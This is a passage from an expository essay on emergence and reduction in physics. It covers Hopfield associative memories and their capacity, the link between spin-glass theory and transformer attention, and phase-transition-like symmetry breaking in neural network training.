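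Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, agrees that sharp transitions need infinitely many particles but thinks they are compatible with reduction. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with something else, such as the parts or smaller systems. He defines reduction as deducing one theory from another, with definitions added to connect their vocabularies. The two seem to conflict, because a valid deduction cannot add content to its premises. Butterfield's solution is to take the limit of infinitely many particles before making the deduction. The sharp transition then follows from the statistical mechanics of the infinite magnet, and it is novel compared with the behaviour of every finite magnet. Someone who keeps the number of particles finite cannot deduce the transition and will conclude that reduction has failed. Butterfield thinks this explains part of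 the dispute.

He also claims that a weaker version of the behaviour appears before the limit, and that only this version is physically real. His example is a magnet in an external field that slowly reverses. A single spin has the average value $\tanh h$, where $h$ is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. In a larger magnet the spins hold one another in place, and the reversal happens over a narrower range of fields. For the mean-field magnet at $T = 0.5$, weighing the two magnetized states against each other gives a long-run average, in a weak field, of

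$$\langle m\rangle \approx 0.96\,\tanh(0.96\,N h)$$

At $h = 0.01$ a single spin averages 0.01, a hundred spins about 0.71 and a thousand spins 0.96, which matches the infinite magnet to two decimal places. Only the infinite magnet jumps as the field passes through zero. But measurements on a large finite magnet would be almost the same as on an infinite one, so the infinite magnet approximates the finite one well enough for prediction.

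Butterfield endorses the philosopher Paul Mainwood's rule that a finite system has a phase transition if its infinite counterpart has a singularity, perhaps only if the finite system is also large enough, which would exclude four spins in a square. Under this rule, water boiling in a kettle counts as a phase transition even though it has finitely many molecules. The rule still depends on the infinite system, so Batterman has a point about where the concept of a phase transition comes from, but Butterfield has the better case on whether the behaviour can be deduced. He admits one large restriction, which is that most systems have no well-defined infinite limit.

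### A magnet that nobody can solve

Gu and colleagues offer a theorem in support of underivability in principle. They consider a flat, endless grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1, in which only neighbours interact. The same block of interactions repeats across the grid, so a short description specifies all of it. An external magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge. They ask what properties the lowest-energy arrangement has.

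The proof uses the grid to simulate a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell repeatedly takes a new value that depends on its own value and its neighbours' values. Gu and colleagues design blocks of spins so that, when a block has its lowest energy, the spins on its far side equal the automaton's rule applied to the spins on its near side. Each row of blocks performs one step of the automaton. The field along the edge supplies the starting values, and the lowest-energy arrangement of the whole grid records the entire run.

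Some cellular automata can run any computer program, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Many other questions about a program's long-run behaviour are undecidable in the same way, including one about the share of 1s over an automaton's whole run. Gu and colleagues add large "magnifier" blocks that settle into all 0s or all 1s depending on a single value in the computation, so that this share largely determines the magnetization. An algorithm that found the magnetization of every such grid would therefore solve an undecidable problem, so no such algorithm exists. The same is true of the correlation length, the distance over which spins vary together.

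The theorem assumes an infinite grid, the exact lowest-energy state (absolute zero) and interactions designed for the proof. It shows that no single method works for all such grids, and its authors acknowledge that many periodic grids can be solved. They expect the result to extend to higher temperatures but do not prove it.

The argument fails for a finite number of spins, because a computer can list every arrangement, calculate each energy and pick the lowest. A ten-by-ten grid has about $10^{30}$ arrangements, too many to check in practice, but the procedure always ends. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite grids with finite problems that are NP-complete, a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A well-known 2015 result about whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest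 energy and the next has the same restriction. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) states the undecidable question for infinite volume.

Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite systems to understand finite ones. That works for the mean-field magnet, where a thousand spins already come close to the limit, but not for their grids, where the program might run for a trillion steps and then change its behaviour. If someone could calculate how large a grid has to be before it resembles the infinite one, the magnetization would be computable after all. The theorem also rules out a new general law that would give the magnetization from the interactions and the edge, because such a law would itself be an algorithm.

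### Carroll and Parola's classification

Much of this dispute turns on words like "novel" and "surprising", which depend on who is looking. Carroll and Parola try to do without them. They describe each level by its possible states and a rule for how those states change in time. Let $a$ be a detailed state, $\Phi$ the coarse-graining that turns it into a summary, and $E_{\text{micro}}$ and $E_{\text{macro}}$ the two rules of change. The higher level emerges from the lower one if

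$$\Phi\big(E_{\text{micro}}(a)\big) = E_{\text{macro}}\big(\Phi(a)\big)$$

at least approximately and under suitable conditions. Letting the system run and then summarizing it gives the same result as summarizing it first and letting the summary run. The Earth's path around the Sun is an example, since the position and momentum of its centre of mass are enough to predict it. Most other ways of throwing away information about the Earth's particles would make the prediction impossible.

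They then sort the cases by how the levels fit together:

| Type | How the levels fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lower level has no natural division into parts | Classical motion from quantum waves |
| 1a | Higher-level parts consist of definite lower-level parts, by a rule that is short to state | Fluid density from molecules |
| 1b | As in 1a, but the rule is hardly shorter than a list of cases | Moving patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton |
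| 2 | Higher-level variables depend on widely scattered parts | A treaty in international relations |
| 3 | The higher level has variables that the lower level does not fix | Some theories of consciousness |

Only Type 3 gives laws that the lower level does not determine. Carroll and Parola find it hard to reconcile with a successful theory of the parts, because such a theory already makes predictions about any collection of them. If the predictions fail, the theory was wrong or incomplete, and if they succeed, there is nothing to add. Extra variables that have no effect until many parts come together would resolve the conflict, but Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to believe in any. Anderson cannot appeal to Type 3 either, because he accepts the reductionist hypothesis.

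### Four questions

Whether a law can be derived is a poor test of whether it is new. The infinite magnet's jump is novel even though it can be deduced. The magnetization of Gu and colleagues' grids cannot be deduced, but it follows no general law. McKenzie defines an emergent property by its novelty alone, and says nobody has established whether irreducibility or singularities are necessary or sufficient for it. Four other questions capture more of what the two sides care about, though no author in the dispute lists them together. For a given behaviour, the answer can be yes to some and no to others.

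1. Does the behaviour become sharp or well defined as the system grows? Batterman and Butterfield agree that phase transitions do, and differ over what follows from it.
2. Is it stated in new variables? Temperature, for example, means nothing for a single molecule. Even Weinberg grants that large systems need such concepts.
3. Do those variables predict without the finer details? This is Carroll and Parola's condition. The Earth's centre of mass meets it, and a random sample of the Earth's particles would not.
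4. Do systems that differ in detail share the law? Crystals made of quite different atoms all carry sound, which is the protection that Laughlin and Pines describe. The undecidable grids have nothing of the kind, because changing the program along one edge can change the magnetization of the whole.

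## Hopfield networks and collective computation

The four questions have fairly definite answers for one kind of neural network, because physicists can derive its behavior from the rule its units follow. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) showed that many on-off units together can act as a memory that restores a whole item from part of it. John Hopfield worked at the California Institute of Technology and at Bell Laboratories, where Anderson also worked. He started from magnets and fluids, where many simple parts produce stable patterns that no part has alone, and asked whether similar effects among neurons could do useful computation.

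Hopfield's example of a stored item is a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference, and ideally the misspelled "Vannier, (1941)" would be too. Hopfield's memory finds an item by its content, whereas a conventional computer memory uses the item's address.

### The model

The network has $N$ units, and each unit $S_i$ is either $+1$ (firing) or $-1$ (silent). Hopfield used 1 and 0, but most later work uses $\pm 1$. Every unit connects to every other with a weight $w_{ij}$ that is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. To update, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total:

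$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} S_j, \qquad S_i \rightarrow \text{sign}(h_i)$$

Updates are asynchronous, meaning that units update one at a time, in random order. To store $P$ patterns, each a list $\xi^\mu$ of $N$ values $\pm 1$, the designer sets the weights to

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$$

Each pattern adds $1/N$ to the weight between two units that have the same value in it, and subtracts $1/N$ if their values differ. The rule is named after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Hopfield took it from earlier work on linear networks. Given a blend of 60 per cent of one stimulus and 40 per cent of another, a linear network returns a similar blend of the two responses. Hopfield's network, whose on-off units feed back on one another, will most likely settle on the first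 response instead.

The textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* works through a network of four units that stores the single pattern $(+1, -1, -1, +1)$. If the network starts at $(-1, -1, -1, +1)$, only the first unit is wrong. The weights to that unit from the other three are $-\tfrac14$, $-\tfrac14$ and $+\tfrac14$, so its input is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.75$, and the unit flips to $+1$, which completes the pattern. If three of the four units start wrong, the network ends in the reversed pattern $(-1, +1, +1, -1)$. Every stored pattern has such a reverse, because the model has the same up-down symmetry as the magnet.

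Why does the network settle at all? Hopfield's answer was to give it an energy, the same one that a magnet with these couplings would have:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} S_i S_j$$

When unit $i$ flips, only the terms that contain $S_i$ change, and the energy changes by $2 S_i h_i$, where $S_i$ is the value before the flip. A unit flips only if its old value and its input have opposite signs, so this product is negative and every flip lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$. In the example, the energy goes from 0 to $-1.5$. The network has finitely many states, so the energy cannot keep falling, and the flipping must stop in a state where no single flip can lower the energy. Such a state is an attractor, and the network reaches it from a region of starting points around it.

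The argument holds only if the units update asynchronously. Take two units with a positive weight between them, in the state $(+1, -1)$. If one updates first, it takes on the other's value and neither changes again. If they update together, they swap values forever. The argument also requires symmetric weights, although Hopfield found that simulated networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights still usually settled.

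Hopfield tested recall by storing five random patterns in a network of 30 units. The network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time when it started with up to five units wrong, but only 20 per cent of the time with twelve wrong. About 85 per cent of runs from random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its reverse, and 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

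Some of these spurious states are mixtures of stored patterns. The lecture notes *Rate-based Recurrent Networks* show that if each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns, the resulting state is stable and agrees with each pattern in about three quarters of its units. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* compares such behaviour in Hopfield's model with the "hallucinations" of modern networks. The resemblance is suggestive, but a language model's false statements need not come from extra energy minima.

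### Crosstalk

Put the network exactly in one of its stored patterns, $\xi^\nu$. For large $N$, the input to unit $i$ is

$$h_i = \xi_i^\nu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{\mu \neq \nu} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \xi_j^\nu$$

The first term is the correct value. The rest is crosstalk, the interference from all the other patterns. If the patterns are random, each product in the double sum is a coin toss between $+1$ and $-1$, and there are about $NP$ of them. Their sum has variance $NP$, and dividing by $N$ brings the variance down to $P/N$. With so many terms the crosstalk follows a bell curve. It flips the unit wrongly only if it has the opposite sign to the correct value and is larger than 1, which happens with probability

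$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \text{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{2P}}\right)\right]$$

where erf, the error function, gives areas under the bell curve. The lecture notes *Memory Capacity* list some values:

| Patterns per unit, $P/N$ | Bits unstable at the first step |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.1% |
| 0.138 | 0.36% |
| 0.185 | 1% |
| 0.37 | 5% |
| 0.61 | 10% |

At $P = 0.138N$ the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.37, so an error requires a fluctuation of 2.7 standard deviations. A network of a thousand units storing 138 patterns would have three or four unstable bits in each pattern. This load does not stand out in the table, and from the first step alone one would expect memory to get worse gradually.

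But the first step gives only a lower bound on the errors because, as *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* points out, a wrong bit makes further wrong bits more likely. Hopfield saw the consequences in a network of 100 units. Recall was almost always exact with five patterns, but with fifteen, about half the patterns drifted to a stable state with fewer than five errors and the others ended up in quite different states. He put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns. Deriving such a limit requires working out whether the errors die out or spread.

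### Spin glasses

The methods for doing so came from the physics of disordered magnets, and partly from Anderson himself. In an ordinary magnet, all the interactions between spins favour alignment. In a spin glass, some favour alignment and others favour opposition, at random, and usually no arrangement satisfies them all. (If the interactions among three spins all favour opposition, at least one pair must still align.) At low temperature the spins can freeze in place while their magnetization stays near zero, because about as many freeze pointing up as down.

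Magnetization is therefore useless as an order parameter here. In 1975 Anderson and Sam Edwards proposed another, $q$, the square of each spin's average over time, averaged over all the spins. It is zero if the spins keep flipping and one if they are completely frozen, whichever way each one points. Chandra and colleagues recount that the two developed the theory in Cambridge on Saturday mornings because Edwards ran a British research funding body during the week. That same year, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced a version in which every spin interacts with every other.

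Hopfield's network lies between a magnet and a spin glass. With one stored pattern, relabeling each unit by whether it agrees with the pattern turns the network into the mean-field magnet. As the number of patterns grows, the weights increasingly resemble the random couplings of a spin glass. Hopfield made the connection himself and cited Kirkpatrick and Sherrington on the many stable states of a spin glass.

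Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, follows this history up to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which went to Hopfield and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In 1985 Hinton and colleagues had introduced the Boltzmann machine, whose units update with some randomness and which visits each state with a probability that depends on that state's energy. Giorgio Parisi, who solved the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, had received part of the 2021 physics prize. William Little had described a network like Hopfield's in 1974, before Hopfield proposed his own.

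### The collapse of recall

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, let the number of units go to infinity while the load $\alpha = P/N$ stays fixed. The load is the control parameter. The order parameter is the overlap between the state of the network and a stored pattern:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \xi_i S_i$$

It is 1 for perfect recall and 0 if the state has nothing to do with the pattern, and the share of wrong bits is $(1-m)/2$. Without random noise in the updates, the overlap must satisfy

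$$m = \text{erf}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the signal and $\alpha r$ is the variance of the crosstalk. The factor $r$ is the part that the first-step calculation leaves out. Wrong bits change the overlaps with all the other patterns, which increases the crosstalk and produces more wrong bits. The lecture notes *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* combine the equations into one, with $x = m/\sqrt{2\alpha r}$:

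$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{erf}(x)}{x} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}e^{-x^2}\right]^2$$

The right-hand side rises to a maximum of 0.138, at $x \approx 1.51$, and then falls. Any smaller load has two nonzero solutions, and the one with the larger overlap is stable. The two merge at a load of 0.138, and above that load the only solution is $m = 0$.

At the maximum number of patterns, the overlap is still 0.967. Amit and colleagues give this as a 1.5 per cent error, although $(1-m)/2$ is slightly over 1.6 per cent. Feedback has raised the variance of the crosstalk from 0.138 to about 0.205, and the share of wrong bits from 0.36 to 1.6 per cent. With any more patterns, the feedback runs away and the network goes from nearly perfect recall to none. This drop in the overlap is discontinuous, unlike the change in magnetization of the mean-field magnet.

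The calculation assumes replica symmetry, a simplification that fails at very low temperatures, so the true limit may be slightly above 0.138. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) report in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation* that some overlap survives above the limit in simulations, though with too many errors to be useful. They consider Hopfield's 1982 estimate of about $0.15N$ to agree with theirs, but the two are not strictly comparable because Hopfield used small networks and units of 0 and 1. He noted that units of $\pm 1$ store twice as much at the same accuracy.

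The limit also depends on what counts as recall. Two other researchers had proved that the patterns are exactly stable only if $P < N/(2\ln N)$. This allows 72 patterns for a thousand units, and the permitted load $P/N$ shrinks toward zero as the network grows. If recall may include a small fraction of wrong bits, the limit on $P$ is proportional to $N$.

Below 0.138 the type of stable state still changes with the load:

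| Load $P/N$, no noise | Stable states |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Stored patterns have the lowest energy, and mixtures of three are also stable |
| 0.03 to 0.051 | Stored patterns have the lowest energy |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | Stored patterns are stable, but spin-glass states unrelated to any of them have lower energy |
| Above 0.138 | Spin-glass states only |

Random noise, which acts as a temperature $T$, lowers the limit. Close to $T = 1$, the limit is about $(1-T)^2$ patterns per neuron, so at $T = 0.9$ the network can store only about $0.01N$ patterns. If the number of patterns stays fixed while the network grows, the overlap obeys the magnet's equation, $m = \tanh(m/T)$. The energy barriers between patterns then grow in proportion to $N$, so a large network stays in the memory it has reached, just as a large magnet keeps its direction.

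### Dense memories and attention

A network of a thousand units has about 500,000 pairs of connections but can store only about 138 patterns. Apart from a constant, its energy in terms of overlaps is $-\tfrac{N}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2$. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function, such as a higher power $n$. In a network of 10,000 units, a matching pattern has an overlap of 1 and an unrelated one typically has about 0.01. Squaring reduces the unrelated pattern's contribution to one ten-thousandth of the match, and a fourth power reduces it to one hundred-millionth. The network can then store far more patterns before crosstalk prevents recall, and its capacity grows as $N^{n-1}$, which is $N^3$ for a fourth power. However, the units now interact in groups of $n$, so a table of pairwise weights no longer describes the network.

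These dense associative memories, or modern Hopfield networks, have an unexpected link to language models. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues studied a version with an exponential function and real-valued states. With stored patterns $\mathbf{x}_\mu$ and current state $\mathbf{s}$, one update is

$$\mathbf{s} \rightarrow \sum_\mu p_\mu \mathbf{x}_\mu, \qquad p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbf{x}_\mu\cdot\mathbf{s}}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\,\mathbf{x}_\nu\cdot\mathbf{s}}}$$

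The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, and the patterns that match the old state best get the most weight. If the products $\beta\,\mathbf{x}_\mu\cdot\mathbf{s}$ for three patterns are 8, 5 and 2, the weights are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so the new state is almost exactly the first pattern. With $\beta$ ten times smaller, the weights are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and the new state is a blend of all three. These updates also never increase the network's energy.

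The same formula appears in attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the design behind most large language models. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token it can draw on. The query corresponds to the state $\mathbf{s}$, the keys correspond to the stored patterns, and $\beta$ is one over the square root of the number of entries in each key. The model then uses the weights $p_\mu$ to average a third set of lists, the tokens' values.

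The match is exact for this one formula, but a transformer as a whole does not behave like a Hopfield network. It applies each attention layer once and passes the result to a layer with different weights, so its state doesn't settle into an attractor. The "stored patterns" are the tokens of the current text and don't persist after it. What the model learned in training is in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and the correspondence doesn't explain how training produces them.

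Associative memory models are now used well beyond computing. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews classical and modern Hopfield networks and surveys their use in modeling how cells specialize and how molecules self-assemble.

### The four questions

The loss of recall becomes sharp as the network grows, which answers the question about size. Describing this loss also requires a new variable, the overlap, which has no meaning for a single unit and can be computed only from the states of all the units together with the stored patterns. The new variables also predict well. Besides the load and the temperature, the equations of Amit and colleagues contain only $m$, $r$ and the spin-glass order parameter $q$, and these determine the share of wrong bits without specifying which bits are wrong.

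Networks that differ in detail share some of this behaviour, but not all of it. Hopfield was looking for this kind of robustness and, like Laughlin and Pines after him, gave sound as an example. When he kept only the sign of each weight, the network still worked as a memory, although it held only $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent, as many patterns at a given error rate. It also still worked when he removed one direction from every two-way connection. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the results to units with a continuous range of outputs. Attractors and recall from fragments are therefore common to many networks, but the capacity of 0.138 patterns per unit is not, and in dense memories capacity grows with a different power of $N$.

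Hopfield derived a memory from simple units, but his success is consistent with Anderson's claim that being able to reduce a system to simple parts does not mean one can construct it from them. First, Hopfield knew from the start that he was after a memory. *Rate-based Recurrent Networks* shows how one can work backwards to the weights by writing down an energy that is lowest at the desired patterns, multiplying it out, and reading off the weight for each pair of units. Second, the limit on capacity turned up in simulations three years before anyone derived it.

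### What changes in a language model

McKenzie distinguishes effective theories from toy models, which show the minimum needed to produce a phenomenon. Compared with a language model, Hopfield's network is a toy model. One line of algebra gives its weights from the patterns it stores. Engineers know the rule for each step of training a language model but have no formula for the final weights.

They also have no list of stored patterns from which to define an overlap. Pei matches the concepts of spin glasses one by one with those of artificial networks and finds no counterpart to the order parameter, though he considers it closely connected to the value of the loss. Researchers who want an order parameter for a trained network have to discover one.

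The capacity calculation assumed random patterns, but text is not random. Non-random patterns can interfere much less than random ones, and the crosstalk vanishes in a large network if every pair has zero overlap. They can also interfere more if they are similar. When Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made two of them similar, both usually remained stable if they differed in 30 bits, but they often merged if they differed in only 10.

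Finally, Hopfield attributed all his interesting results to strong feedback between units, whereas activations flow forward from layer to layer within each pass through a language model. The quantity that falls step by step is the loss during training, as the weights change. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, applied the physics to training, which they treated as a random process with a temperature. This leads to a probability distribution over whole networks, with the weights taking the place of the spins.

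## Broken symmetry and order parameters during training

If a network's weights take the place of spins, its loss takes the place of the energy, and the symmetries that training can break are those of the loss. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, list seven common kinds, of which four matter here:

| Symmetry | Change that leaves the outputs the same | Symmetric state | Where it occurs |
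|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Swap two hidden units along with their connections | The two units are identical | Fully connected layers |
| Sign flip | Reverse the signs of all weights into and out of a unit | All these weights are zero | tanh units |
| Rescaling | Multiply the weights into a unit by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number | Both sets of weights have equal size | ReLU units |
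| Double rotation | Multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse | Both matrices have reduced rank | Attention, linear layers |

(A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) These symmetries hold for any training data. If the four hidden units in Hohm's small network apply tanh, permutations and sign flips alone give $24 \times 16 = 384$ settings of the weights that compute the same function. A layer of 64 such units has about $10^{108}$ equivalent settings.

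A network is in a symmetric state if applying the symmetry leaves its weights unchanged. For example, swapping two identical units changes nothing. Ziyin and colleagues measure how far a network is from such a state by averaging the weights over all the versions that the symmetry produces and taking the squared distance from the network's weights to that average. If two units have one weight each, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 for both and the squared distance is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$.

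Gradient descent cannot leave an exactly symmetric state, because two identical units receive identical gradients and so stay identical throughout training. Engineers therefore start from random weights, which make every unit different, so on a strict reading the permutation symmetry is already broken before the first step. It still makes sense to say that training breaks the symmetry if the network starts so close to a symmetric state that the difference hardly matters, or if the order parameter measures something that random weights lack, such as agreement with the task.

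### Two weights

The smallest network that breaks a symmetry has two weights. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should learn to multiply by $s$. With a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$$

Reversing both signs leaves $L$ unchanged, and so does swapping the weights. For positive $s$ and $\lambda$, the loss is flat in both directions only at points where $a = b$. With $w$ for their common value, the loss becomes

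$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - (s - \lambda)w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^4$$

If $\lambda$ is at least $s$, the loss is lowest at $w = 0$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the middle term is negative and outweighs the last term near zero, so the loss is lowest where $w^2 = s - \lambda$.

Take $s = 1$. For $\lambda$ of 1 or more, the network settles at $w = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.99$ it settles at $w = +0.1$ or $-0.1$, and at $\lambda = 0.19$ at $+0.9$ or $-0.9$, with the sign depending on where it started. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the control parameter and $w$ is the order parameter. The magnitude of $w$ grows as the square root of the distance below the transition, as the magnetization does just below the critical temperature.

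This transition has a perfectly sharp corner even though the network has only two parameters, so sharpness alone does not show that size matters. A finite magnet has no such corner because heat makes it average over its arrangements. Gradient descent without noise stops at a single minimum, and the position of that minimum can have a sharp corner even when the loss function is smooth.

Noise blurs the corner by letting the network cross from $+0.9$ to $-0.9$. The lowest path between them passes through zero, where the loss is 0.33 higher. If the noise acts as a temperature $\tau$, the waiting time grows as $e^{0.33/\tau}$, which is about 27 at $\tau = 0.1$ and $10^{14}$ at $\tau = 0.01$. By coincidence, these are the factors for the mean-field magnet at $T = 0.5$ with ten and a hundred spins. A tiny network with low noise can stay on one side for as long as a magnet with many spins.

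### Learning one mode at a time

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function, so it can only compute a linear map. Its training is still nonlinear, because its weights multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how this training proceeds. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has a strength $s$, its singular value. From suitable starting weights, the modes evolve independently.

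With one hidden layer, each mode behaves like the two-weight network without the penalty. Let $u = ab$ be how much of the mode the network has learned, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For $a = b$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

Growth is slow while $u$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $u$ approaches $s$. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) summarizes the result as a series of S-curves, one for each mode, with time constants inversely proportional to the strengths. Solving the equation for three strengths gives:

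| Strength $s$ | Time to half, starting from $u = 10^{-3}$ | Time to half, starting from $u = 10^{-6}$ | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 58 | 22 |

The network learns strong modes first, and the loss can fall in visible steps. Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each mode rises but not the rise itself, so the steps look sharper next to the plateaus between them. For given starting values, adding hidden units changes neither duration, so the sharpness comes from the small initial weights and not from the number of parts. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) notes that nonlinear networks behave much the same way in experiments.

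Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, restore the penalty and vary its strength $\beta$ as a physicist would vary an external field. They study the fully trained network, assuming unlimited data, no noise, and input correlations that align with the modes. With one hidden layer, a mode of strength $\eta$ grows continuously from zero as $\beta$ falls below $\eta$. In their example, the strengths are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, each mode follows the two-weight formula, $w^2 = \eta - \beta$. At $\beta = 0.4$, the network has learned two modes, with $w^2$ of 0.55 and 0.15. At $\beta = 0.2$, it has also learned the third, with $w^2$ of 0.1.

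Learning a mode also breaks the rotation symmetry of the hidden layer. The layer must use one direction for the first mode, and any direction would do. With two hidden units, the equivalent solutions form a circle. With $d$ units, they form a sphere along which the weights can move in $d - 1$ directions without changing the loss. A wider layer has more free directions, but the mode still appears at exactly $\beta = \eta$.

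With two or more hidden layers, Ladewig and colleagues find that the transitions become discontinuous. Three weights in a row are enough to see why:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - w^3)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda w^2$$

Near $w = 0$, the penalty grows as $w^2$ but the benefit of fitting the target grows only as $w^3$, so $w = 0$ remains a local minimum for every positive $\lambda$. With $s = 1$, a second minimum becomes lower than the one at zero when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.40. At that point the second minimum is at $w \approx 0.79$, where the product of the three weights is half the target. If $\lambda$ then rises slowly, the network stays in this second state until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.47. The three-weight network therefore has a sudden transition and a state that depends on its history, even without a large-system limit.

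### Hidden units that specialize

A large-system limit does matter when hidden units have to divide up a task. Researchers study this with a teacher network, which has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and a student network, which trains on these examples. The standard design is the soft committee machine, in which $N$ inputs feed $K$ hidden units and the output combines their activations with equal weight. Swapping the student's hidden units therefore leaves its output unchanged.

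*Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* compares the weights $\mathbf{J}_i$ into each student unit with the weights $\mathbf{B}_j$ into each teacher unit through their overlap

$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{J}_i \cdot \mathbf{B}_j$$

In the unspecialized state, every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. After specialization, each has a large overlap $R$ with one teacher unit and a smaller overlap $S$ with the others. The difference $\Delta = R - S$ is the order parameter. With two hidden units, a student unit's overlaps might be 0.6 and 0.6 before the transition and 0.9 and 0.1 after it. Random starting weights have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $\Delta$ starts near zero even though no two units are identical.

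The control parameter is $\alpha$, the number of examples relative to the size of the network. When examples are scarce, a committee machine does no better than a linear model, according to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, and without nonlinear units it never specializes. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds that, for smooth activation functions, $\Delta$ grows continuously from zero with two hidden units but jumps with three or more. With very many hidden units, the transition takes on the order of $NK/\beta$ examples, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the training temperature, so noisier training requires more examples. The transition also depends on the activation function. For ReLU units, *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds a continuous transition, with $\Delta$ proportional to $(\alpha -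 \alpha_c)^{1/2}$ just above the critical value $\alpha_c$.

All these calculations let $N$ go to infinity. As with the magnet, $N$ appears inside an exponential that gives the probability of each value of the order parameter. In a small student trained with noise, the transition would therefore be blurred and the units would occasionally swap roles, but both effects should fade as $N$ grows. The large number is the number of weights into each unit, so there can still be only two hidden units. Among the transitions during training, this one comes closest to Anderson's mechanism, though the theory describes students in equilibrium and relies on simplifying assumptions such as replica symmetry.

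The overlap also requires a known teacher, which a language model does not have. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, look instead for structure in the weight matrix. When a large random matrix is multiplied by its own transpose, the eigenvalues of the product fill a band with definite edges. Training adds a signal from the data to the random starting weights. When the signal is strong enough compared with the remaining randomness, one eigenvalue leaves the band, and its eigenvector starts to overlap with the signal.

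In the simplest case, a linear student learns from a linear teacher that has a single mode. At a learning rate of 0.01, the random part of the weights shrinks by 1 per cent per step while the signal grows toward full strength. For a square matrix with starting weights of standard size, the formulas of Park and colleagues imply that the eigenvalue escapes after 69 steps, once the random part has halved. They report similar behaviour in nonlinear networks and in deep networks trained on real data.

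The band has exact edges only for an infinitely large matrix. In a finite matrix the edges fluctuate, so in theory this transition also sharpens as the matrix grows. Unlike in the magnet, the data determine the direction of the signal.

### Is symmetry the common cause?

Ziyin and colleagues propose that one mechanism underlies many such effects. Their main hypothesis is that the breaking and restoration of parameter symmetries largely determine when learning speeds up, how complex a function the network learns, and how abstract its representations become from layer to layer.

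For the first part, they trained a student network with five layers of 64 tanh units to imitate a teacher of the same shape, using 300 examples and 50,000 steps of gradient descent without weight decay. The student's weights began near zero, and its first-layer units differed on average by only about $10^{-4}$. The loss fell in stages separated by plateaus, and the rapid falls coincided with the distance between some pair of units passing a threshold. This is weak evidence that symmetry breaking causes the falls, because any burst of learning moves the weights, which tends to drive units apart. The experiment also used only one width.

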